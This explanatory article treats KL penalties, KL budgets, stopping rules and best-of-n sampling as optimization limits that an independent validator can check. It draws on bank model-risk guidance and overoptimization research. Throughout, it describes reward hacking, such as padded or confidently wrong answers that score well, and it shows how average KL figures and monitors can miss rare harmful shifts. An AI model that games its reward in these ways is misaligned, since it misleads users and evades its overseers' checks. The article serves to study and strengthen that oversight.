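# KL penalties, early stopping and optimization budgets as limits that a reviewer can check

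## What does a limit on optimization protect against, and who reviews it?

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its outputs and adjusting it so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Developers use it to turn large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, from models that continue text into ones that answer questions and carry out tasks. The score is nearly always a proxy for what the developers want, and optimizing it hard enough produces outputs that score well but aren't useful. Developers therefore limit the optimization. Some penalize the model for moving away from the version that training started from, some cap that movement, and some stop training before the score peaks. Each limit rests on a claim about safety, and a reviewer who had no part in the training can test much of that claim.

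### The score and what it stands for

Researchers call the model in training the policy. It assigns a probability, written $\pi(y|x)$, to each possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$. The reference model, usually the copy that developers saved just before reinforcement learning began, assigns its own probabilities, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$. It never changes, so developers can measure how far the policy has drifted from it.

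Training maximizes a proxy reward, a score that stands in for the true reward because no one can measure the true reward directly. The true reward is the quality the developers want. For a bank's customer-service assistant, that might be whether customers get a correct answer they can use.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the proxy comes from people's choices. Annotators read two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one, though another language model can do this more cheaply. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, on many of these choices until it can score a single response on its own. Usually, the gap between two scores gives the predicted probability that a person would pick the higher-scoring response. A gap of 1 means about 73 per cent, and a gap of 3 about 95 per cent. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the policy repeatedly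 writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely, usually with no annotator reading them. Some training runs replace the reward model with a program that computes the score, for instance by running tests on code the policy wrote. That score is also a proxy, since code can pass every test and still be wrong.

Answer length can be a reasonable proxy for quality until optimization pushes it too far. Suppose annotators compare answers to customers' questions about bank fees, and the answers run from 40 to 200 words. They will often rightly prefer the longer answer because the shorter one left out a condition or a deadline. A reward model trained on those choices will tend to score longer answers higher, which does little harm within that range. Reinforcement learning then lengthens the answers to 600 words, with the question restated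 and the same caveat in three places. The scores keep rising even though the customer can no longer find the fee, because the annotators never compared 600-word answers and the reward model had no data from which to learn to score them lower.

Reward hacking is behaviour that earns proxy reward without doing what anyone wanted. Overoptimization occurs when raising the proxy reward lowers the true reward, and experimenters have measured where it begins. A limit on optimization is meant to stop the process before that point, or at least before the damage is large. It keeps the policy's responses similar to those the annotators judged, where longer responses still tend to be better, but it doesn't fix the reward model.

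### Distance in nats

To hold a policy near its reference model, developers need a number for "near". The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y|x)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

For each response, the KL divergence calculation divides the policy's probability by the reference model's and takes the natural logarithm. It then weights each result by how often the policy gives that response and adds them up. The total is in nats.

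Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B, and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. After training, the policy gives A 0.9 and B 0.1. Response A contributes 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5), or 0.529, to the KL divergence, and response B contributes 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or −0.161. The policy's divergence from the reference model is the sum, about 0.37 nats. If training had changed nothing, it would be zero. If the policy always answered A, it would be ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, which is the maximum possible with this reference model.

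Unlike ordinary distance, KL divergence depends on the order of the two models. Swapping them in the example gives 0.51 nats instead of 0.37. Each response is weighted by its probability under the policy, so a response that the policy has nearly stopped giving hardly counts, however common it was in the reference model. A response counts heavily if the policy gives it often and the reference model almost never did, and if the reference model gave it a probability of exactly zero, the divergence is infinite. Real language models have too many possible responses to compute the sum exactly, so developers estimate it from samples of the policy's output and average over prompts.

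### The safety claim and its three assumptions

A developer might make the safety claim that "the policy stays close enough to the reference model for the reward to remain accurate." A reviewer can neither accept nor reject this claim, because it gives no number for "close enough" and no margin of error for "accurate." The claim also rests on three assumptions, any of which can fail while the others hold: the reference model is acceptable, the reward is accurate near it, and the chosen distance measure captures the drift that matters.

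A KL divergence of zero means that the policy and the reference model behave identically, faults included. If the reference model misstates a fee in one answer out of twenty, a policy that stays very close to it will misstate fees at about that rate. So someone has to examine the reference model for the intended use. This step is easy to skip because the reference model is often an intermediate product that no customer has used. A good record in conversation is also weak evidence of how the same model would handle payments.

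Developers can report how often the reward model agrees with annotators on pairs of responses held out of its training. If those pairs came from the reference model, the figure measures accuracy at a distance of about zero from that model, but the claim depends on accuracy at the distance the trained policy reaches, and on the responses that training has favoured. Training favours responses that score high, whether because they are good or because the reward model overrates them, so the trained policy's output will tend to contain more overrated responses than a random sample from the reference model would. A reviewer would want new human ratings of the trained policy's responses to compare with the reward model's scores for them.

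KL divergence measures changes in the probabilities of responses, regardless of their content. In the two-response example, a policy that gives A a probability of 0.9 and a policy that gives B a probability of 0.9 are both 0.37 nats from the reference model. If A quotes the right fee and B the wrong one, the same distance can reflect a large improvement or a serious fault. Averaging over prompts can also hide large changes. The average is 0.37 nats whether a policy shifts its responses to every prompt by 0.37 nats or shifts them by 37 nats on one prompt in a hundred and leaves the rest unchanged. With a shift of 37 nats, a policy can always give a response that the reference model would give about once in 10^16 tries.

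### What conceptual soundness means for a bank model

Banks in the United States have had supervisory guidance on reviewing the assumptions of their models since 2011. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which oversees national banks, developed the original guidance with the Federal Reserve, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted it in 2017, according to the OCC bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026). Bankers knew it by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. The consultancy Management Solutions (2026) finds that the new text keeps the conceptual structure of the old one.

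A validator is a reviewer, independent of the developers, who judges whether a model is fit for its use. The agencies divide validation into three components. Conceptual soundness concerns how the developers built the model and why it ought to work. Outcomes analysis compares the model's output with what happened, and ongoing monitoring tracks whether performance holds up as products, clients and markets change. Under the guidance attached to the Federal Reserve letter, the validator checks conceptual soundness by assessing and documenting the model's design, its construction and the testing done during development. Design includes "key modeling choices, assumptions, qualitative judgments, and data selection". Each item has a plausible counterpart in a training run with a KL limit, though the right-hand column below is an analogy and isn't part of the guidance.

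| Item in the guidance | Counterpart in a training run with a KL limit |
|---|---|
| Key modeling choices | Which model serves as the reference; how large the penalty or cap is |
| Assumptions | Acceptable reference model, accurate reward nearby, suitable distance |
| Qualitative judgments | What annotators were told to count as a better response |
| Data selection | The prompts and response pairs behind the reward model |
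| Construction | Whether the training code computes the divergence that the documents describe |
| Developmental testing | Proxy reward, KL divergence and human ratings at successive points in training |

The agencies write that evaluating the theoretical construction may be important for some models, while interpretability measures (ways of seeing what drives a model's output) or benchmarking against other models may be more practical for others. This flexibility suits KL limits because much of the evidence about them is experimental. The agencies still expect a critical look at the quality and extent of the developers' evidence. They also say that a model's inherent risk rises with the number of assumptions it needs and how critical they are, and the one-sentence safety claim needs all three of its assumptions to hold at once.

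The guidance calls this kind of scrutiny "effective challenge". Reviewers need the expertise to criticize the model, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organization to get something changed. For a KL limit, a validator with that standing could have a training run stopped earlier or send a finished model back. Validation generally comes before first use. When a bank cannot wait, the agencies suggest closer attention to the model's limitations, along with controls such as restrictions on use.

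Most banks would buy access to a language model from the company that trained it, which makes the model harder to review. The agencies acknowledge that a vendor may withhold code, data or methodology, but they still describe understanding the conceptual soundness of a vendor's model as sound practice. A bank's validator cannot compute a KL divergence without the reference model's probabilities. Unless the developer discloses the figure and how it was calculated, only the developer's own reviewers, or outsiders given access by the developer, can test its claim about the divergence.

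### Why this remains an analogy

SR 26-2 does not require anyone to review a language model in this way. The agencies state that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that non-compliance will not lead to supervisory criticism. (The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) says only that non-compliance "alone" will not.) Supervisors can still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mostly to banking organizations with more than $30 billion in assets. A footnote excludes generative AI (systems that produce content) and agentic AI (systems that take actions) because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The agencies leave the choice of controls for such tools to the bank's own risk management.

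The reward model fits the guidance's definition of a model more closely than the policy does. The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. A reward model takes in text and outputs a number, but does not generate text. The definition leaves unclear whether an examiner would treat it as a model in its own right or as part of the generative system it helped to train.

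In the April bulletin, the OCC said the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management that would consider generative and agentic AI in particular. *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), from the consultancy CRA and dated 9 July, still described the request as planned. News coverage up to early December 2026 shows no sign that the agencies had issued it, though a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, could have gone unreported. The FDIC has published a request for information that mentions agentic AI, but it is about how examiners review banks' information technology, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*.

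The OCC has meanwhile issued its own framework for its bank examiners, *Super Intelligence* (2026), dated 4 November. "Super intelligence" is the current federal term for what earlier documents called artificial intelligence. In a footnote, the OCC confirms that the April principles apply to systems that are neither generative nor agentic, and that the new framework better fits generative and agentic systems. The framework bases the level of scrutiny on consequences. A simple agent with authority to initiate transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts. On that view, a small KL divergence would not by itself justify a lighter review.

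The framework is not binding either, although Schroeder, in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*, reported for Reuters that banks typically comply closely with such guidance. It does give the analogy some official support. According to a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), certain model risk management principles "may be instructive" for developing, validating and monitoring these systems, with the scope, frequency and independence of the work adapted to the use. A second law firm's summary, Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), adds that validating a system only once may be insufficient where outputs vary from run to run or where updates and prompts change behaviour. A KL figure from the end of training is measured only once.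 It is also an average, and Morrison Foerster report that monitoring under the framework may cover rare events that could cause material harm as well as average performance. A validator who followed that advice would need separate evidence about rare responses.

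## How do KL penalties, KL budgets and stopping rules work?

The usual way to limit drift is to charge for it. The policy earns the proxy reward $r$ minus a price, $\beta$, for every nat of KL divergence from the reference model, and training maximizes the difference:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

With a KL budget, developers instead set the maximum divergence they will accept, $K$, and look for the highest proxy reward within that limit. A stopping rule leaves the reward unchanged and ends the run when some measurement, often the divergence, reaches a stated level.

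Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used the penalty when they trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to continue stories in a chosen style and to summarize text. They subtracted the charge response by response:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

The KL penalty lowers the score of a response that the policy gives more often than the reference model did, and slightly raises the score of one that it gives less often. Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty to preserve variety and to keep the policy where the reward model was valid. In the story tasks, it also had to keep the text coherent and on topic, because the human raters judged only style.

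### The policy that the penalty aims at

For a single prompt, a short calculation gives the best possible policy. The appendix of *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) does it with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, which keeps the probabilities summing to one. Setting the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ to zero gives

$$r(y) - \beta\left(\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

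Since $\lambda$ and $\beta$ are the same for every response, this rearranges to

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The optimal policy's probability for each response is the reference probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, then divided by $Z$ so that the probabilities sum to one. A large $\beta$ keeps all the multipliers close to 1, so little changes, while a small $\beta$ shifts most of the probability to the highest-scoring responses. A response that the reference model never gives still has zero probability, whatever its score.

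Substituting $\pi^*$ back into the objective gives a second form of it:

$$J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy and the second can only reduce the total, so the maximum is $\beta \ln Z$, and only $\pi^*$ achieves it. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets $\pi^*$ as the result of a Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Under this interpretation, the reward model's errors also count as evidence, and they affect a response's weight exponentially. If the reward model overrates a response by 3 points, the error multiplies that response's weight by 1.8 at $\beta = 5$ and by 20 at $\beta = 1$.

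### An example with three responses

Suppose a bank's assistant can answer a question about a fee in three ways. Response A is a vague reply of no use to anyone, B gives the right fee, and C gives the wrong fee in a polished and confident paragraph. The reference model gives them with probabilities 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01. The proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 5, because the reward model likes the polish, and the true rewards are 0, 1 and −1. Before training, the average true reward is 0.29 − 0.01, or 0.28. The formula for $\pi^*$ gives the rest:

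| $\beta$ | KL divergence (nats) | A | B | C | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 0.700 | 0.290 | 0.010 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.012 | 0.647 | 0.328 | 0.025 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 3.5 | 0.031 | 0.621 | 0.342 | 0.037 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.156 | 0.538 | 0.368 | 0.094 | 0.84 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 1.67 | 0.235 | 0.265 | 0.499 | 2.76 | −0.23 |

At first the policy mostly replaces vague answers with correct ones. The true reward peaks at a KL divergence of about 0.03 nats, and by $\beta = 1$ the assistant gives the wrong fee half the time. The proxy reward rises with each row of the table, so someone monitoring only the proxy would not see the true reward start to fall.

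The penalty is working as intended at $\beta = 1$. Response C is now 50 times as likely as before, so the penalty subtracts 3.91 from its score of 5, leaving 1.09. Responses A and B have become less likely, so the penalty adds 1.09 to A's score of 0 and 0.09 to B's score of 1. All three now have the same penalized score, so shifting more probability between them would not improve the training objective.

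### Why K tells a reviewer more than beta

In this example, each $\beta$ leads to exactly one $K$. Lowering $\beta$ always raises the divergence, as long as the policy still gives responses with different proxy scores. For any budget $K$ up to a maximum, the policy with the highest proxy reward is the $\pi^*$ whose divergence equals $K$. The matching $\beta$ is the rate at which proxy reward increases per additional nat at that point. The maximum here is ln 100, or 4.61 nats, which the policy reaches when it always gives C, so a budget of 10 nats would not constrain it.

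The optimum depends only on the ratio $r/\beta$, so rescaling the rewards changes the effect of $\beta$. If the developers multiply every proxy reward by five and leave $\beta$ at 5, the KL divergence at the optimum rises from 0.012 nats (the second row of the table) to 1.67 nats (the bottom row), even though the $\beta$ in the configuration file hasn't changed. Published values of $\beta$ are therefore hard to compare. Ziegler and colleagues used 0.1 for one summarization task and 0.03 for another. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes OpenAI's InstructGPT models, reports that human ratings were best with $\beta$ at about 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at both 0 and 2. That is good evidence that the setting matters, but a validator can't infer from it whether 0.02 would be cautious or reckless with a different reward model.

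Papers also differ on whether a larger $\beta$ strengthens or weakens the KL penalty. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) multiplies the divergence by $1/\beta$ in one experiment, so a larger $\beta$ weakens the penalty.

Putting rewards on a common scale helps only partly. Ziegler and colleagues normalized their reward model to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on the reference model's responses, but runs with the same $\beta$ and different random seeds still sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences. The formula for $\pi^*$ describes where training would settle if it ran to completion, and real runs stop earlier. After 2 million story continuations, Ziegler and colleagues' policies still earned clearly less than the highest reward possible at their KL divergence.

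Aouad and colleagues write the budget as a cap on the average divergence across prompts. Because the same $\beta$ applies to every prompt, most of the divergence occurs on prompts where the proxy scores differ widely, and the average can hide a large change on those prompts.

### Steering toward a target, and stopping

Ziegler and colleagues dealt with the scatter between seeds by choosing a target divergence and letting $\beta$ adjust during the run:

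$$e_t = \text{clip}\left(\frac{\text{KL}_t - \text{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\text{KL}_{\text{target}}},\, -0.2,\, 0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\, e_t)$$

The controller calculates the gap between the measured divergence and the target as a percentage of the target, caps it at 20 per cent in either direction, and changes $\beta$ by a tenth of the result. With a target of 6 nats, a reading of 6.6 raises $\beta$ by 1 per cent. A reading of 9 raises it by 2 per cent, the maximum for one update. According to the documentation for PyTorch's *AdaptiveKLController*, a ready-made version of the method, this pulls the model back when the divergence is too high and lets it stray further when the divergence is too low.

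The controller also loosens the penalty whenever the policy is under its target. The policy therefore uses up its KL budget, and it can exceed the budget for a while because doubling $\beta$ takes at least 35 updates. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) shows one run in which the reward began to fall partway through. The paper attributes this to the policy having already moved so far that the growing KL term overwhelmed the reward. *Pixelis* (2026) describes a more elaborate controller that also responds to accumulated error and to the speed of change. It is designed to hold the divergence between 0.10 and 0.20 nats per token (a token is a word or piece of a word). It too steers toward a midpoint, and its penalty has an upper limit.

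A cap needs a rule about what happens when a run exceeds it. In *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024), the researchers used an adaptive controller and discarded every run that finished with a KL divergence over 20. In their experience, larger values went with repetitive reward hacking. This numerical accept-or-reject test is close to what a validator would want, but the threshold came from the researchers' own earlier runs and would need new evidence to support its use elsewhere.

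Stopping early may have much the same effect as the penalty. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) trained policies with several penalty sizes and scored them with a gold reward model, a large reward model standing in for the true reward. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. A larger penalty made the gold score level off sooner, as stopping the run would have, and at a given divergence the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score. Gao and colleagues caution that the result could be sensitive to their training settings. If it holds for a given system, a reviewer can focus less on $\beta$ and ask for the divergence at each checkpoint and the rule used to choose which checkpoint to keep. A rule that stops at a stated $K$ still needs a reason for that $K$, and proving that a stopping point is safe requires further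 assumptions about the proxy's errors.

### What PPO's clipping limits

Many of these runs use proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that has its own restraint on policy changes. PPO collects a batch of responses from the current policy and updates the policy several times on that batch. For each token, it compares the updated probability with the probability when the response was generated. Once a favoured token's probability has grown by a set factor, commonly 1.2, clipping removes the incentive to raise it further.

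The next batch comes from the updated policy, and the allowance is then measured from that policy. If a one-token response starts with a probability of 0.01 and that probability grows by a factor of 1.2 per batch, it passes 0.5 after 22 batches. Ziegler and colleagues' story runs had nearly 2,000 batches. The probability of a longer response can change faster, because the factor applies to each token separately.

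According to Gao and colleagues, clipping slows the drift from the starting model, but it doesn't limit the total drift. In their runs without a KL penalty, the divergence from the starting model grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so doubling the steps would roughly quadruple it. The 2023 paper on advantage-induced policy alignment similarly reports that PPO without KL control reached a higher reward with a significantly higher divergence. If a developer cites clipping as the limit on optimization, the reviewer still needs to know how far the trained model moved from the starting model.

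### Best-of-n and its formula

Developers can also optimize against a reward model without training the policy at all. In best-of-n sampling they draw $n$ responses from the reference model and keep the one with the highest proxy reward. The divergence then follows from $n$ alone:

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The derivation uses each response's percentile $u$ in the reference model's ranking by proxy reward. If no two responses tie, $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1 for a single draw, and the percentile of the best of $n$ draws has density $n u^{n-1}$. The divergence is therefore the average of $\ln(n u^{n-1})$ for the winning response, or $\ln n$ plus $(n-1)$ times the average of $\ln u$. That average is $-1/n$, so the divergence is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$.

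Best-of-4 therefore has a KL divergence of 0.64 nats, and best-of-1,000 about 5.9. Gao and colleagues went up to 60,000 draws and reached only about 10 nats. When responses can tie, the formula overstates the divergence. In the fee example, it gives 5.9 nats for 1,000 draws, although the maximum possible is 4.61.

Different methods can produce very different true rewards at the same divergence. On the fee question, best-of-4 gives the right fee 72 per cent of the time and the wrong one 4 per cent, for an average true reward of 0.68 at an actual divergence of 0.45 nats. The KL-penalized optimum at the same divergence has a true reward of about 0.17. Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the scores, so C's score of 5 gives it no more advantage than a score of 1.1 would. The KL-penalized optimum weights answers exponentially by score, so a 5 raises C's probability much more than a 1.1 would.

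PPO policies are not exact optima. Gao and colleagues found that both improvement and overoptimization required far more KL with PPO than with best-of-n. They conclude that KL should not be used to compare amounts of optimization across methods. A KL budget measured on best-of-n samples therefore can't be applied unchanged to a reinforcement learning run.

### What a KL figure has to specify

"Ten nats" is not yet a checkable limit, because developers count in different ways.

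KL can be reported per token or per response. The sample code in Lambert's *Lecture 10*, part of a course on training language models, measures KL by adding up the log-ratios over all the tokens in a response. Ziegler and colleagues' targets of 6 and 10 nats were also per response. Their continuations were 24 tokens long, so those targets equal 0.25 and 0.42 nats per token. The *Pixelis* target of 0.15 nats per token looks stricter, but it would add up to 75 nats over a 500-token answer.

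The penalty uses $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, which is 1.67 nats at $\beta = 1$ in the fee example. The reverse, $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, is 0.75 nats. Both directions appear in the literature. Lambert describes research that uses the reverse direction to predict how much a model forgets during training.

The reference model for measuring KL divergence is usually the instruction-tuned model that training started from, but it can also be an earlier reinforcement learning checkpoint, according to Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Replacing the reference between rounds of training restarts the measurement from zero. Based on how KL grew in their runs, Gao and colleagues assume that the square roots of the rounds' divergences add up. If so, three rounds of 4 nats each leave the policy 36 nats from where it began, not 12. Sampling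 settings can also change the reference. For example, Ziegler and colleagues measured from a version of GPT-2 that they had already adjusted to favour its likelier words.

Developers estimate the KL divergence from samples by averaging a function of the log-ratio $\ell = \ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Three such estimators, called k1, k2 and k3, are in common use. The table applies them to the fee example at $\beta = 1$, where the true divergence is 1.67. Its last column assumes that the code differentiates the estimator as part of the training loss, using responses drawn from the current policy.

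| Estimator | Formula | Average | Standard error, 100 responses | What its gradient reduces, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | $\ell$ | 1.67 | 0.23 | Nothing |
| k2 | $\ell^2/2$ | 3.96 | 0.37 | $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$ |
| k3 | $e^{-\ell} - 1 + \ell$ | 1.67 | 0.13 | $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$ |

For measurement, k3 is the best estimator here and k2 is badly off, though k2 improves as the two models get closer. For training, only k2 gives the intended gradient. The gradient of k1 averages to zero because the probabilities always sum to one, so a team that puts k1 directly into the loss can have an accurate KL chart and a penalty that doesn't work. With k3, the penalty acts on the reverse divergence instead.

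Ziegler and colleagues avoided the problem by subtracting the log-ratio from the reward, so the algorithm treats it as part of the reward. Others put the penalty in the loss. Lambert notes that open-instruct, an open-source training codebase, does this with a fixed $\beta$ of 0.05. A reviewer of such code has to check which estimator the program reports and which one it differentiates.

An average KL over the training prompts describes only those prompts. If the training set was mostly general conversation and a bank's customers ask about disputed payments, the developers need to measure KL again on questions about disputed payments. They should report the spread as well as the average.

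A reviewer has good reason to read the code as well as check the KL divergence. Ziegler and colleagues introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. That alone would normally have produced gibberish, but the bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, so the policy sought the worst-rated text while staying close to natural language. Raters had been told to mark sexually explicit text very low, and the policy soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished. The penalty had kept the output fluent, as intended, so a check on the divergence alone could easily have missed the fault.

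### The most that K nats can change

Under one condition, a budget does give a guarantee. Let $X$ be any quantity that depends on the response, with mean $\mu$ under the reference model. Call $X$ sub-Gaussian with scale $\sigma$ if, for every number $t$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\left[e^{t(X-\mu)}\right] \le e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$$

Roughly, extreme values of $X$ are no more common than they would be under a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Aouad and colleagues prove the bound below for normally distributed rewards, but the relevant step in their proof uses only this inequality.

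The proof starts from the optimum of the penalized objective. With $\beta = 1$ and $t(X-\mu)$ in place of the reward, no policy can score more than $\ln Z$, so every policy within the budget satisfies

$$t\,(\mathbb{E}_\pi[X] - \mu) \;\le\; K + \ln \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\left[e^{t(X-\mu)}\right] \;\le\; K + \frac{t^2\sigma^2}{2}$$

Dividing by a positive $t$ leaves $K/t + t\sigma^2/2$ on the right. This is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, which gives

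$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[X] - \mu \le \sigma\sqrt{2K}$$

The same argument applied to $-X$ limits how large a decrease can be. The bound also holds after averaging over prompts if the same $\sigma$ works for every prompt, because the square root of an average is at least as large as the average of the square roots.

For a validator, the useful choice of $X$ is the reward model's error, the proxy reward minus the true reward. The true reward must then have risen by at least the gain in proxy reward minus $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Another choice is any yes-or-no fault, such as misstating a fee. A quantity confined to an interval is sub-Gaussian with a scale of half the interval's width, so $\sigma$ is at most 0.5 for a fault rate. Under a budget of 0.02 nats, the rate can then rise by at most 10 percentage points, and under a budget of 0.5 nats by at most 50. At 2 nats the bound is 100 points, so it excludes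 no possible change. Because of the square root, halving the permitted change requires cutting the budget to a quarter.

The bound can be very loose. In the fee example, the error is 0 for A and B and 6 for C, so $\sigma = 3$ is a safe value. At $\beta = 5$, the proxy reward rises by 0.11, and the bound allows the error to rise by as much as 0.47. The bound therefore doesn't rule out a fall in the true reward, although the true reward rose.

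Estimating a smaller $\sigma$ from data is risky, because $\sigma$ has to account for responses that the reference model seldom gives. A validator who drew 50 responses to the fee question would have a 61 per cent chance of never seeing C, and in that case would record an error of zero for every response. When the errors are heavy-tailed, no finite $\sigma$ exists, and the bound gives no protection at any budget above zero.

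## What happens to true reward as the proxy is optimized further?

The bound $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ describes the worst that a KL budget allows. To find out what usually happens, researchers optimize a policy against a proxy and judge the quality of its responses at many points along the way. True reward usually rises at first and then levels off, and in many experiments it falls with further optimization. Two formulas describe this curve well enough to locate its peak, but their coefficients apply only to one training method and one proxy, and most of the evidence for them comes from experiments that used a model in place of human judges.

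### A curve judged by people

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI used RLHF with PPO to train language models to summarize Reddit posts. To see how far they could optimize against a reward model, they trained a range of policies against an early version of it, with different KL penalties. Paid raters then compared each policy's summaries with those written by the original posters.

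With light optimization, the summaries improved. With more, raters liked them less than the reward model predicted, and then the summaries got worse. Eventually the reward model's predictions were anti-correlated with the raters' preferences. One policy had a KL divergence of 250 nats, or more than 5 nats per token, since the summaries were meant to be under 48 tokens long.

Stiennon and colleagues also ran best-of-n against ROUGE, an older automatic score based on word overlap with a reference summary. Human preference peaked sooner than with the learned reward models, and at a substantially lower level. This shows that overoptimization also happens with proxies that aren't learned, and that a better proxy can delay it. The learned reward models had faults too. When people edited summaries to make them both better and shorter, the larger reward model scored the edited version higher only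 62.6 per cent of the time, while other people preferred it 76.4 per cent of the time.

Curves like this are expensive to produce because human judgments are so noisy that each point requires many of them. The researchers on this project agreed with one another on only about 73 per cent of comparisons.

### A gold reward model in place of the raters

Gao and colleagues avoided the cost of human raters by using a gold reward model in their place. They chose the InstructGPT project's reward model, which has 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and defined its score as the true reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. The researchers held back a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against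 each proxy and tracked the gold score. The PPO runs had no KL penalty, except in the experiment on penalties.

They shifted the gold scores so that the initial policy averaged 0 and scaled them to a variance of 1. A gain of 1 is therefore one standard deviation of the gold score. With $d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}$, these two formulas fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

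Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are coefficients fitted to the measured curve, with separate values for each method. For a given $\alpha$, a larger $\beta$ means that the gold score peaks after less optimization. Developers can only find this $\beta$ by measuring the gold score, whereas they choose the KL penalty coefficient, which is also written $\beta$.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to $n = 1{,}000$, or about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment up to $n = 60{,}000$, or about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new gold scores well. For the PPO formula, they fitted the early part of each run and checked the prediction against the later part. That is weaker evidence, because they had already seen the later data when they chose the formula.

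The PPO formula has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, where training starts, and Gao and colleagues think it probably doesn't hold there. If the gold scores were normally distributed, no policy could gain more than $\sqrt{2}\,d$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, the formula exceeds that limit at every KL divergence below about 0.13 nats, so a validator can't use the formula to justify a very small budget.

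### Where the curves peak

The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so

$$d_{\text{peak}} = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R_{\text{peak}} = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

The gold score peaks at a distance of $d = \alpha/2\beta$, which a figure caption in Gao and colleagues' paper mistakenly gives as the maximum score. The gain returns to zero at $d = \alpha/\beta$, which is twice the distance and four times the KL divergence of the peak.

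For reinforcement learning the slope is $\alpha - \beta \ln d - \beta$, so

$$d_{\text{peak}} = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R_{\text{peak}} = \beta\, d_{\text{peak}}$$

For example, if $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, true reward peaks at $d_{\text{peak}} = e^{1.5}$, or 4.48, which squared is a KL divergence of 20.1 nats. The gain in true reward at that point is 0.4 × 4.48, or 1.79. It falls back to zero at $d = e^{2.5}$, where the KL divergence is about 148 nats.

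The next table keeps $\alpha$ at 1 and varies $\beta$.

| KL divergence (nats) | Gain, $\beta = 0.3$ | Gain, $\beta = 0.4$ | Gain, $\beta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.70 | 1.52 | 1.34 |
| 10 | 2.07 | 1.71 | 1.34 |
| 20.1 | 2.46 | 1.79 | 1.12 |
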